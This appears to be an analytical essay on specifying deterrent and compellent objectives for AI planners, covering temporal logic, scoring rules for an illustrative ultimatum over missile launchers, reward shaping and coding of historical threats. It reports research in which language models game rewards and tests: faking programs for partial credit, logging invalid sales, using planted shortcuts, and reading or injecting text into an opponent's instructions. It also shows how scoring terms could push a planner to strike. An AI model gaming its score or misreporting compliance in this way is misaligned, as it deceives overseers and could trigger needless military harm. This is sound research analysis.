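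Linear temporal logic can't exclude it, because a formula there describes what happens in a history, not what else could have happened. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) extends the notation to games between several players. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the players in group A have a strategy that makes φ true whatever the others do. In one of the paper's examples, a railway controller can keep a train out while it is outside the gate without permission to enter. The controller alone can't make the train come in, because the train can always stay where it is, but the two together can get it through.

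Compellence resembles getting the train to come in, because the result depends on a move that the other player must be able to withhold. Deterrence resembles keeping the train out, except that the controller can bar the gate, which would be brute force. In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang (2026) gives the example of a locked door, which leaves a person unable to enter, not merely unwilling. Wang is partly interested in containing AI systems, where the designer wants inability. A deterrent objective must instead require that the target remain able to do the forbidden thing.

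The formula should define the forbidden act as an attempt, not a success. Alur and colleagues give a small game in which one player can't guarantee a result and the other can't prevent it, and many invasions are like that. An enemy can still try to attack across a trench that makes the attack hopeless, so the trench can count as deterrence.

The test must also apply to the planner's chosen plan, not to every move the challenger could make. If the target had to be able to refuse no matter what the challenger did, a homeowner who owned a bulldozer would never count as coercing anyone, even if she left it in the garage. Let CAN(φ) mean that the target still has a way to make φ true once the plan is fixed. A plan that uses the bulldozer on Thursday fails this test, and a plan that only threatens to sue passes it.

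This conflicts with how engineers normally use temporal logic, which is to accept a system only if its formula is true in every history the system allows. If y were true in every history a plan allowed, the target would have no way to refuse, so the plan would be brute force. A coercive plan has to allow some histories in which it fails. The same is true of deterrence, because a plan that rules out every attack has disarmed the adversary. A planner that ranked plans by how firmly they guaranteed the result would therefore tend to choose force under either goal.

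If the plan can't guarantee the result, the planner has to predict what the target will choose, which requires knowing the target's preferences. *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) adds preferences to a logic of action. It defines influence as acting so that every rational choice left to the other agent leads to the desired action. In its example, a person likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. Someone else eats the apple, so she takes the banana. She could have taken the pear, so the act is still hers. A threat can have the same effect by attaching a penalty to a choice instead of removing one. The definition is broader than coercion because it also covers rewards, and applying it correctly requires an accurate list of the target's preferences.

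A log of events isn't enough to establish that the target could have refused. Majumdar and colleagues prove a similar result for their own condition, which depends on the paths not taken as well as the one taken. Researchers who classify past threats as compliance or conquest need other evidence to judge whether the target could have refused. A planner can check this in advance using its own model of the situation, but the result is only as reliable as the model.

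### From English to a formula

Few commanders will write temporal logic by hand, so a language model would probably translate what they say. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on fifteen requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each. GPT 5-mini was right on 63% of its attempts and GPT 5.2, the best, on 83%. The errors included 32 formulas that left out part of the requirement, 29 with a badly framed basic statement, and 23 that could be true while someone was violating the requirement.

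The models did worst, at 17%, on a rule that allowed a manual override except under two conditions. They typically wrote that the override is permitted when neither condition holds, which leaves it unregulated when one does. They scored 27% on a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while the others listen, often covering the speaker but omitting the listeners. Length was not the main source of trouble. Threats contain many such rules. For example, "If you trespass, I will prosecute" doesn't mean "I will prosecute only if you trespass", and only the second assures people that they won't be prosecuted if they don't trespass.

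Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested models on translating 5,900 sentences about abstract placeholders into temporal logic. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68–69% correctly and GPT-5.5 63–67%, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew more complex. A program generated the formulas at random, so many were less natural than a commander's instructions would be. But when coloured regions on a robot's map replaced the placeholders, Opus 4.7 got only 48% right. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, had found the same weakness in earlier systems, which handled the logic reliably but did poorly at tying its symbols to a particular setting. For a coercive objective, tying the symbols to a setting means deciding what in the real world counts as y.

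Checking a formula's grammar doesn't help much to catch mistranslations. In tests of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a purpose-built translator from natural language to temporal logic, 93.7% of the outputs were well formed, but only 27.8% had the right meaning.

The Virginia driving code is the closest thing to a diplomatic text in this research. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) had several models propose formulas, compared the behaviour each allowed, and fed the disagreements back for revision. The method scored between 76% and 100% on standard tests. On the driving code, whose sections average 273 words, the first drafts all agreed in meaning for only 25% of sections, compared with 87% for a set of short robot instructions. After revision, human raters judged that 89 of 106 formulas passed a check on one sample violation each, though a wrong formula can also pass this check.

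One section of Virginia law orders drivers to pull over for an ambulance "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". Saha and colleagues present their system's translation of this rule as a success, and it does handle the exceptions well. But it translates the time limit as F ("eventually"), which sets no deadline, so a driver who delays the ambulance for its whole journey and pulls over an hour later satisfies the formula. In another section, a list of dangerous manoeuvres was reduced to "never drive aggressively", because the vocabulary supplied to the models had no separate terms for them. "Never commit aggression" would be a similarly empty objective for a deterrent planner, because it doesn't specify which acts count as aggression.

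A person could review the formula before the planner used it, but might misjudge what it allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic rules would keep a player safe and let it finish its task in a game of capture the flag. The participants were right 45% of the time on average and leaned towards approving the rules. Translating the formula back into plain English, as Bayat and colleagues do, may work better, though an officer may still take "eventually" to mean "soon".

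### The two formulas side by side

The full objectives also use X for "at the next moment", → for "if ... then", and ∧ for "and". The proposition p means "the challenger is punishing the target", and d means "the challenger makes a further demand". Once x becomes true, it stays true. D, T, H and L are calendar dates. Each full formula joins the clauses in its column with ∧. The planner tests the success clause on the history it predicts, and the other clauses on every history that its plan leaves possible.

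| What the clause settles | Deterrence | Compellence |
|---|---|---|
| Success | G≤D ¬x. The target does not commit the act up to date D. | F≤T G≤H y. The result holds by date T and lasts until date H. |
| The target's freedom to disobey | G≤D CAN(X x). At every moment, the target could still attempt the act at its next move. | G≤T (¬y → CAN(G≤T ¬y)). Until the target complies, it could still hold out to the deadline. |
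| The promise to a target that obeys | G≤D (¬x → (¬p ∧ ¬d)). While the target refrains, it faces no punishment and no further demand. | G (y → X(¬p ∧ ¬d)). Once the target complies, punishment stops at the next moment, and neither it nor a new demand follows while the result lasts. |
| The limit on pressure | No clause needed while the target refrains. | G (p → CAN(F≤L y)). The challenger punishes only while the target could still comply by date L. |

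Both columns include the clause against brute force. In the deterrence column, it has to use "at the next move". If it used "eventually" instead, the planner could destroy an army that would take ten years to rebuild and still satisfy the clause, because the enemy would eventually be able to attack. The limit on pressure forbids punishing a target that the challenger has made unable to comply. It also ends the punishment at the deadline L, since nobody can comply by a deadline that has passed.

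The deterrence goal has three clauses and one date, while the compellence goal has four clauses and three dates. Another author could split or merge the clauses, so the difference in dates is more reliable. Schelling's limits on timing apply to all three compellence dates together. Once an intruder has crossed the line, a defender who wants him to leave needs the compellence goal in the right-hand column.

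If neither side does anything, every clause in the deterrence column stays true until date D, but the success clause in the compellence column fails at T.

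## Scoring deadlines and partial compliance

A planner that ranks plans by a numerical score can give partial credit for compliance, which temporal logic can't. Someone then has to decide how many points to give when the target meets three quarters of a demand, and a modest change in that number can switch the planner's recommendation from waiting to bombing.

### Forty launchers in thirty days

All the figures in this example are illustrative. A government demands that a neighbouring state remove 40 missile launchers from a border zone within 30 days, and threatens air strikes if it doesn't. By day 30 the neighbour has removed 30 of them. The government's planner compares three options:

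- Striking costs 20 points, which stand for lives, money and diplomatic damage, and has a 50% chance of getting the other ten launchers removed.
- Extending the deadline by a month costs 12 points, because forces have to stay on alert, and has a 40% chance.
- Accepting what the neighbour has done costs nothing and leaves the ten launchers where they are.

If a strike or an extension fails, the 30 launchers stay away. Full success is worth 100 points, but the designer could award the points in several ways. An on-time rule gives 100 points if all 40 launchers are gone by day 30 and nothing otherwise. An any-date rule gives 100 points once all 40 are gone, however late. A proportional rule gives 2.5 points for each launcher removed.

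| Scoring rule | Accept | Extend | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-time | 0 | −12 | −20 |
| Any-date | 0 | 28 | 30 |
| Proportional | 75 | 73 | 67.5 |

Under the proportional rule, for example, extending has a 40% chance of scoring 100 points and a 60% chance of scoring 75. The average is 85, and subtracting the 12-point penalty leaves 73.

The on-time and proportional rules both rank acceptance first, but for different reasons. Under the on-time rule, the planner has already failed, so further action can only lose points. It would also accept if the neighbour had removed no launchers. Under the proportional rule, the last ten launchers are worth 25 points, and a 50% chance of gaining 25 points doesn't justify a strike that loses 20. Under the any-date rule, the same ten launchers are worth 100 points.

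The right rule depends on what the launchers can do. If ten are enough to destroy the capital, removing the other 30 achieves little, and the any-date rule is close to what the government cares about. If each launcher adds the same danger, the proportional rule is closer. A compromise would square the fraction removed. Accepting the removal of three quarters of the launchers would then score 56.25 points, striking about 58 and extending about 62. Each of the three options therefore ranks first under some rule that a reasonable official might approve.

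### Deadlines that keep moving

Suppose that extending the deadline lowers the score by only 5 points, perhaps because the forces were going to be in the area anyway. Under the any-date rule, extending now scores 35 and striking still scores 30. The scores don't depend on how many extensions the planner has already granted, so if this one fails, the planner faces the same options and scores a month later and extends again.

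A planner that looks more than one move ahead would extend the deadline even with the original penalty of 12 points. It could extend once and strike only if that failed, which gives a 40% chance of 100 points and a 60% chance of a position worth 30. With the penalty subtracted, this plan scores 46, well above the score for striking at once.

Extending the deadline can be reasonable. If each extension had a 40% chance of working and lost the planner 5 points, the launchers would be gone after 2.5 extensions on average, for a total loss of 12.5 points. But the 40% presumably depends on the neighbour expecting a strike when the deadline passes. After three extensions, the neighbour probably expects a fourth. A planner that still assumes 40% will keep extending the deadline because it ignores how its earlier extensions have reduced the chance of success.

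The author could instead subtract one point from the value of success for each day of delay. Extending the deadline by a month, which carries a penalty of 5, then scores 23. Striking, which is assumed to work at once if it works at all, scores 30 and ranks first again. A term that looks like a mild preference for punctuality can therefore lead the planner to choose bombing.

### After the deadline has passed

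The on-time rule includes the deadline Schelling thought a demand needs. But it gives the planner no reason to carry out its threat after the deadline, because a strike on day 31 can't make the launchers leave by day 30. A neighbour that knows the rule can work out on day 1 that the planner will have no reason to strike.

The government would have done better with a planner that was sure to strike if the neighbour missed the deadline. Suppose the neighbour has a 70% chance of complying on time if it is certain that a strike will follow failure, and a 20% chance if it is certain that none will. A planner bound to strike after a failure can expect 70 points from compliance, minus 6 for the 30% chance of losing 20 points by striking, which gives 64. A planner that will never strike can expect 20. The binding plan therefore ranks first on day 1. But if the planner rescores its options on day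 30, it follows its objective correctly and drops the threat.

A deterrent planner can also lose its incentive to carry out a threat. Suppose a planner earns 100 points if nobody attacks before the end of the year and loses 20 for retaliating. If an attack comes in March, the 100 points are gone, so retaliating scores −20 and doing nothing scores 0. Any objective that a single event can settle has this weakness, so it doesn't make compellence harder to specify than deterrence, but it does come up more often in compellence. A planner whose deterrent threat works never faces this choice, while a compellent planner reaches its deadline whenever the target is slow, and then has to deal with partial compliance, such as 30 launchers out of 40.

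One fix is to score an outcome the planner can still affect. The defender could earn points for each further day without an attack, or for getting the intruder to withdraw, so that retaliation is worthwhile if it prevents the next attack. The any-date rule likewise gives a planner attempting compellence an outcome it can still affect. In both cases, the planner carries out the threat only if doing so looks useful at the time, and a target may be able to ensure that it never looks useful.

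### A term for keeping threats

A commitment term gives the planner a direct incentive to carry out its threats by deducting points if it announces a threat, the target defies it, and the planner does not follow through. With a deduction of 25, the scores under the on-time rule are −25 for accepting, −37 for extending and −20 for striking, so the planner strikes. The deduction has to exceed the 20 points lost by striking, or the planner will still choose not to strike.

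The incentive to carry out threats should also be a deduction rather than a bonus. If the planner earned 25 points for every threat it carried out, it would gain a net 5 points each time a threat was defied, after the 20-point deduction for the strike. It could then raise its score by making demands that nobody could meet.

The same deduction becomes dangerous when the author adds it to the proportional rule. Accepting falls from 75 to 50 and extending from 73 to 48, while striking stays at 67.5. The planner now bombs a neighbour it would otherwise have left alone, one that has given up three quarters of its launchers. It would also bomb a neighbour that had removed all 40 if the planner's sensors had missed the removal of the last ten. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system. An AI agent bound to a threat could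 bring disaster there because no person would decide whether to respond to the alarm. The same report notes that some commitments may be credible only if people can't intervene, which gives governments a reason to hand the decision to an AI.

A second government can copy the first. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a possible arms race in commitments, using the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

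A commitment term can protect the assurance as well as the threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that ransomware works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's files after payment. A planner could lose points for striking, or for making a new demand, after the target has complied. Protecting the assurance is much less dangerous than protecting the threat, because a planner that applies this penalty by mistake holds back from a strike.

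Language models don't necessarily behave as the arithmetic predicts, though the evidence here comes from announcements that weren't threats. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned nine models a publicly announced action in six standard games, then let them choose privately what to do. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, but they hadn't chosen it themselves and faced no penalty for breaking it. In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (2026), three models made their own announcements over ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 never departed from its announcements in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, while Llama 4 Maverick did so 98.6% of the time in a game about whether to visit a crowded bar.

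Other results point the opposite way. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), models played a game in which each could contribute to a common pool and pay to punish others. The median model paid to punish in 97% of runs, although two smaller Qwen models never did. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishing, even though punishment in a repeated game, unlike a strike under the on-time rule, could have improved later behaviour. A designer therefore can't assume, without testing, that a language-model planner will drop a pointless threat or keep a useful one.

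### Time limits in learning systems

Many AI systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Researchers in this field had to deal with deadlines long before anyone considered setting one for a coercive planner.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a system working to a deadline needs the time remaining as an input. Otherwise it can't distinguish situations that differ only in the time remaining, even though they call for different actions. In one of their examples, an agent in a safe place can jump for a reward of 1, but it lands in a trap that subtracts 1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, so that the episode ends before the trap subtracts anything. An agent can learn this plan if it has a clock, but without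 one it can do no better than stay where it is.

In another example, a car is in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car up a place, while overtaking has an 80% chance but also a 10% chance of a crash. The agent with a clock adapted its choice to the time and distance left, while agents without one settled into fixed habits regardless of the time.

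Both examples have counterparts in the launcher crisis. Under the on-time rule, a strike that could work overnight would score 30 on day 29 but −20 on day 31. A planner following this rule might therefore attack before its own deadline and never after it, which is the reverse of what an ultimatum promises. The jump into the trap resembles a settlement that removes the launchers on day 30 and collapses on day 31.

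Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in a fixed time. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end, which would have left it lying on the ground if the simulation had continued. For tasks that continue past the cut-off, they propose adding the estimated future value of the final position to the score. A robot trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. A planner could similarly count the estimated future value of the situation at the end of its assessment period, but it would need a good estimate of how long the neighbour will keep its launchers away.

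Current language models also have trouble tracking elapsed time. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of AI agents negotiate a job contract in four to six minutes. When the agents received the time limit only at the start, two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations. When every message also showed the seconds remaining, they reached one in 32%. The same model was able to negotiate, since it reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations when the limit was counted in turns instead of seconds.

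A line urging the agents to hurry, without a number, worked even better than the countdown. Results varied widely by model, and the countdown made a statistically reliable difference in only five of ten configurations. A designer who writes "by day 30" into a model's instructions should probably also make sure the software keeps giving the model the date, though a month-long ultimatum is a different task from a five-minute conversation.

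### Credit for progress

A system that receives a reward only at the end may take a long time to earn one, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a technique called reward shaping. In 1998, the researchers Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The bicycle went round in circles near its starting point.

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the mistake with a numerical example. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward therefore earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back earns a net 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this indefinitely. A planner that gained 2.5 points whenever a launcher left the border zone, and lost nothing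 when one returned, would have the same fault. The neighbour could give the planner a perfect score by driving a single launcher out and back 40 times.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general repair. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the system for changes in potential. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is

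F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for a little less. In Klassen's example, a step back now costs an extra 3 points, so going forward and back loses 2, exactly as it did before anyone added rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form never changes which plans are best. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may change them, unless the designer can assume something more about the task.

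The proof works because the intermediate potentials cancel. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding up the changes in potential along any history leaves only the final potential minus the initial one. Every plan has the same initial potential. For the best plan to stay the same, the final potential must not depend on what the system did either, and designers usually set it to zero.

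Under this last condition, a planner that collects 75 points as 30 launchers leave has to lose those points when the episode ends. Accepting the neighbour's partial compliance then scores 0, as it did under the any-date rule. The proportional rule lets the planner keep the 75 points, so it does more than aid learning. It amounts to a decision that removing 30 of the 40 launchers is worthwhile, and the people responsible for the policy should make that decision.

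Bahrpeyma adds that the theorem extends to games with several players. Reward shaping of the right form does not change the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to switch. So in theory a designer can reward a planner for progress during training without giving the target anything new to exploit.

When partial credit is permanent, a language model can learn to collect it without attempting the task. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a small Qwen model to write programs in Lua. A program that passed every test received a reward of 1, and one that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer received 0.2. The model's reward from these wrong answers rose faster than its reward from correct programs. It often submitted a program, labeled a "draft", that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

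In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained another small Qwen model on requests with two requirements, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When the model could already meet one requirement much more easily than the other, it could end up learning only the easy one under half credit, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the two were about equally hard, either reward usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where only half credit worked. An ultimatum may also pair an easy demand with a hard one, such as publishing an inventory of launchers and dismantling them. A planner trained on half credit for each might learn to obtain the inventory but not the dismantling.

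Partial credit can also penalise success by an unexpected route. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) scores a model's reasoning by how many steps of a reference solution it reaches. If this were done naively, an attempt that reached many of the steps and then failed could outscore one that solved the problem another way. The method avoids this by giving full credit for any earlier step that later progress has made unnecessary. A planner that expected the neighbour to truck its launchers to a depot would need a similar rule, or it might give the neighbour a lower score for destroying them on site.

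### Gaming by current models

A planner may also exploit a score without any help from the target. The sales-quota test that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built is much like day 30. It is the last day of the quarter, and the model doesn't have enough valid sales. It can meet the quota only by counting invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount. On average, this setting produced some of the highest rates of gaming in the study. A planner short of ten launchers might similarly count vehicles that had only moved behind a hill.

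The remedies that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested worked unevenly. Telling models not to log invalid sales nearly eliminated gaming in that setting, but comparable instructions helped less in programming tasks. Whoever writes the instructions can also forbid only the tricks they have thought of. In a data-entry task with one set of instructions missing, allowing models to skip the impossible item cut fabricated answers to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate was 7%. By analogy, a planner should have an approved way to report that the demand will not be met on time.

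Models seem to cheat more when they have less room to succeed honestly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid shortcuts in text games, such as a file containing the answer, and automatically recorded whether models used them. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and made two puzzles harder by adding disks to one and shuffling the tiles more in the other. Most of the five models in this experiment cheated steadily more as difficulty increased. Across 21 games, twelve models took a shortcut in 17% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A tight deadline that leaves a planner few honest ways to succeed might have a similar effect.

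More training on the flawed score doesn't necessarily help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed models in simple grid worlds with a visible score and a hidden one that measured what the designers wanted. The models often did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one. Further reinforcement learning didn't correct this, because the models had already found a strategy that scored well and never came across the safe one.

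Researchers planted the loopholes in these other experiments too, so the rates don't indicate how often gaming would occur in a real headquarters. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, is similarly cautious about applying the result of an earlier experiment on gaming by reasoning models to other settings, though it found the measurement reasonably sound.

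### A target that stops at the credited level

The neighbour can exploit the score too. Suppose it knows the proportional rule and the original costs, and wants to keep as many launchers as it can. If it removes none, striking scores 30 and extending the deadline scores 28, so the planner strikes. Once it has removed nine, extending scores slightly more than striking. Once it has removed 29, accepting scores highest, and the neighbour can keep the other eleven without being struck. If the fraction removed is squared, as in the compromise rule, the neighbour has to remove 34 but can still keep six. It can also choose which launchers to give up, and would presumably start with the oldest.

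A similar problem arises in strategic classification, where people who know a pass mark adjust their behaviour to reach it. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), candidates change only as much as they need to pass, so an examiner should never set the mark below the true standard and may do better to set it above. A coercer has less freedom to raise its demand. It can't demand 50 launchers from a neighbour that has 40, and asking for more than it wants in some other way makes compliance more burdensome and the coercer's promise to stop less believable.

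Lowering the demand can still leave an incentive to fake compliance. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models a candidate who faces the same threshold repeatedly and can either improve or, with less effort, fake improvement. If the threshold is low and passing brings a lasting advantage, the examiner can't fully discourage faking, and some candidates improve part of the way and fake the rest. The neighbour might likewise move 20 launchers and hide nine under netting, much as Iraq disclosed some of its weapons to UN inspectors in the 1990s and concealed others.

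The experiments on language models give good reason to expect that a planner may count doubtful removals as real, but they don't test an opponent that chooses where to stop. Roth and colleagues come closest, with two-player games in which a model could cheat by reading its opponent's instructions or by inserting text into what the opponent saw. Models read the instructions in 17.5% of runs and inserted text in 3.8%, and describing the opponent as weak or strong made little difference. But those models were exploiting files left open to them, not a scoring threshold.

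In the experiments, a researcher would notice the problem by comparing the score with what the model was supposed to do. In the launcher crisis, neither side has a reason to report a problem, because the neighbour is content to keep eleven launchers and the planner accepts a score of 72.5 points. The government could keep its scoring rule secret, but the neighbour would then have to guess how many launchers to remove. It might remove only 20, believing that to be enough, and face another month of pressure or worse.

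## How researchers have coded success in real threats

Political scientists who study how often threats work face much the same task as the designer of a planner's score. They must define what counts as a threat and as success, then apply those definitions to crises that fit them badly. The main attempt to do this for compellence is Sechser's 2011 Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which contains 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001. Until then, researchers had mostly studied deterrence. A search of political science journals from 1960 to 2006 found 152 security articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title, and four with "compellence" or "compellent".

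### What counts as a compellent threat

An episode enters the dataset if one state explicitly demands that another change the status quo in some material way, and threatens military force if it refuses.

The word "explicitly" excludes hints and unstated demands. A threat may fail because the target misunderstood it, and Sechser wanted cases in which both sides agreed on what the challenger was asking for. Because the dataset leaves out vague demands, it can't show how much vagueness lowers the chance of success. But an explicit demand does not guarantee compliance, since targets fully complied in fewer than half of the episodes that met this criterion.

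Sechser also excludes threats between countries already at war. He expects these to work differently because the challenger no longer has what Schelling called the last clear chance to avoid a clash. He leaves out threats against rebels and terrorist groups too. Dean Rusk's message to Hanoi in May 1965 would probably be excluded both because it was vague and because it came during a bombing campaign. Success rates from this dataset are therefore a poor guide to a bombing campaign like Rolling Thunder.

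Sechser includes threats that may not have been serious. A government may be bluffing, or may intend to attack whatever the answer. It may also demand something outrageous in the hope of a refusal, as Austria-Hungary did with Serbia in 1914. Sechser keeps these cases because people often recognise an insincere threat only afterwards, and dropping them with hindsight would remove the evidence on why targets believe some threats and not others. This is sensible for a historian, but it means the overall success rate includes threats from governments that did not want compliance, so it probably understates how often sincere demands succeed.

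The rules must also define what counts as one threat. Several demands backed by a single threat count as one episode, so a long list of demands that Japan presented to China in 1936 counts once. Britain and France made new threats of force each time they made new demands over German reparations, so those crises count several times. A threat against two countries counts as two episodes, as when the Soviet Union threatened Britain and France over Suez in 1956. Suppose a target accepts nine demands and refuses a tenth. The dataset would record one episode, perhaps of partial compliance, if a single threat backed all ten demands, but nine successes and one failure if each demand came with its own threat.

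### Whose status quo

Sechser included the word "material" in response to a dispute from the 1980s. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected cases of extended deterrence, in which a state threatens to defend a third country. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein objected that many of these cases could equally be compellence, depending on whose view of the status quo one took. Besides the American threats over Taiwan, they cited Panama, which broke away from Colombia in 1903 under American protection. The United States was deterring an invasion of Panama. In Lebow and Stein's view, it was also compelling Colombia to accept Panama's independence, because Colombia had to refrain from crushing the revolt.

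The material test classifies a threat by whether the target would have to change anything on the ground to comply. Colombia could comply by staying where it was, so the threat was deterrent. The test gives a similar result for Imia, an islet that Greece and Turkey both claimed in 1996. The two countries took turns planting their flags there and warning each other to give up the claim. Whoever had just planted a flag already held the islet, so the other side could comply by doing nothing.

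A warning that China's premier, Zhou Enlai, gave in 1950 is harder to classify. He warned that American troops must stay south of the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. At least one scholar has called the warning compellent because Washington had already approved an advance into the North. Sechser leaves it out because American troops had not yet entered the North, and a decision does not change the status quo until it is carried out.

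Two researchers applying this test should usually reach the same answer, and a dataset depends heavily on such agreement. But a government can change how its threat is classified by acting before it makes the threat. Demanding a disputed island is attempted compellence, while seizing the island overnight and warning the previous owner the next morning to drop its claim is deterrence.

The test also leaves out what the target feels it is losing, which is central to several explanations of why compellence is harder. Colombia presumably felt that it was losing Panama, whatever the map showed. If those explanations are right, some threats that count as deterrent under the test will meet the resistance that theorists expect of compellence. Sechser's rule lets researchers label cases consistently, but comparing success rates also requires labels that match what makes targets resist.

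### Compliance, force and coincidence

Sechser codes compliance as full if the target meets the main substance of the demands and partial if it gives in to some of them but not all. Everything else is non-compliance. Coders have to judge which demands count as the "main substance", especially in the 73 of 210 episodes that involve more than one kind of issue, such as territory and reparations.

A separate variable, compulsion, records how fully a challenger that used force achieved its demands. In 1991, for instance, the American-led coalition's threat failed to make Iraq leave Kuwait, but the coalition then drove it out by force. Compliance and conquest look the same in a bare log of events, as the temporal formulas showed, but historians can also read what the governments said to each other.

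Limited force is harder to code, because a few shells may be a warning but a long battle may leave the target with nothing to decide. Sechser's dataset records whether the target suffered at least 100 deaths. He chose not to judge whether force was symbolic, because another researcher might judge differently and be unable to reproduce his results. He picked 100 because the historical sources are too imprecise to support a threshold of 50 or 25, not because the theory of coercion implies that number.

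Some targets eventually do what the challenger demanded, but for reasons other than the threat. In 1979 Iran rejected American demands to release the hostages taken at the embassy in Tehran. It released them in 1981, by which time the threat of force had faded. Neither variable counts this as a success, although it satisfies the formula F y, "eventually y". To exclude it, a researcher has to judge why Iran acted and when the threat had lapsed. Both judgements are fairly easy in this case, but they would be much harder if a challenger set no deadline and the target gave way after the challenger's interest had been fading for six months.

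None of the codebook's eleven variables records a deadline, how long compliance lasted, or whether the challenger kept its promise after the target complied. A country that handed over a province and retook it a year later could therefore look the same in the data as one that gave it up permanently. A planner trained to predict the compliance variable would learn nothing about whether a settlement was likely to last.

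### What partial compliance does to the rate

Targets fully complied in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4%. Sechser counts only these as successes, and his article does not report how many of the other 123 involved partial compliance. The table shows how the success rate would change under three hypothetical numbers of partial cases.

| Partial cases among the 123 | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
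|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.4% | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| 40 | 41.4% | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| 60 | 41.4% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

Counting only 18 partial cases as full successes would raise the success rate to 50%, and counting 37 would raise it to 59%. Other researchers have found these two success rates for deterrence. If each partial case counted as half a success, reaching those rates would take 36 and 74 cases.

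### Comparing the two kinds of threat

Huth (1988) found that extended deterrent threats worked about 59% of the time. Danilovic (2002), using different data, found that such threats among great powers worked 50% of the time. Sechser notes that both rates are higher than his 41.4% for compellent threats, which fits the common belief that compellence is harder. He calls this conclusion tentative because the situations that prompt governments to deter may differ from those that prompt them to compel, and a proper comparison would have to correct for that.

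Danilovic studied great powers confronting each other, while in Sechser's data the target is a minor power in 206 of the 242 challenger-target pairs. So even if every researcher had defined success the same way, the three rates would still describe different sets of countries.

Petersen compared deterrent and compellent threats in 1986 and found that deterrent threats succeeded more often. Sechser finds two faults in Petersen's data on compellence. Petersen treated every war between states as a failed compellent threat, although many wars begin without any demand. Egypt and Syria, for example, attacked Israel by surprise in 1973, but the data record them as having made a threat that failed. Counting such wars makes compellence look less successful than it is. Petersen also included attempts to present the other side with an accomplished fact, such as the Soviet Union's secret construction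 of missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet leaders had made no demand and hoped to finish the sites before anyone noticed, so that the Americans would only have to accept them.

The figures for deterrence may overstate its success, because a target that stays put may never have meant to act. Lebow and Stein argued that many of the threats in Huth and Russett's data responded to ambiguous or nonexistent challenges. Such cases could account for the whole difference between the success rates of deterrence and compellence. At the rate in Huth's study, 59 of 100 deterrent threats appear to succeed. If 30 of those 59 targets had no intention of attacking, then deterrence worked against 29 of the 70 that did, or 41.4%, which is the same as Sechser's rate for compellence. The 30 is an invented number, but nobody has a reliable count.

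A dataset of stated threats may also understate how often deterrence succeeds, because the most effective deterrent threats may be ones that nobody has to state. Sechser considers this omission much more serious for deterrence than for compellence, since it is hard to hint at a demand for a specific action. The true success rate of deterrence could therefore be well above or well below 59%.

Sechser suggests that data on compellence may be a better guide to the effects of threats in general than data on deterrence, because a challenger is unlikely to demand what the target already meant to give up. He knew of no such case among his 210 episodes.

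### Three American threats, coded again

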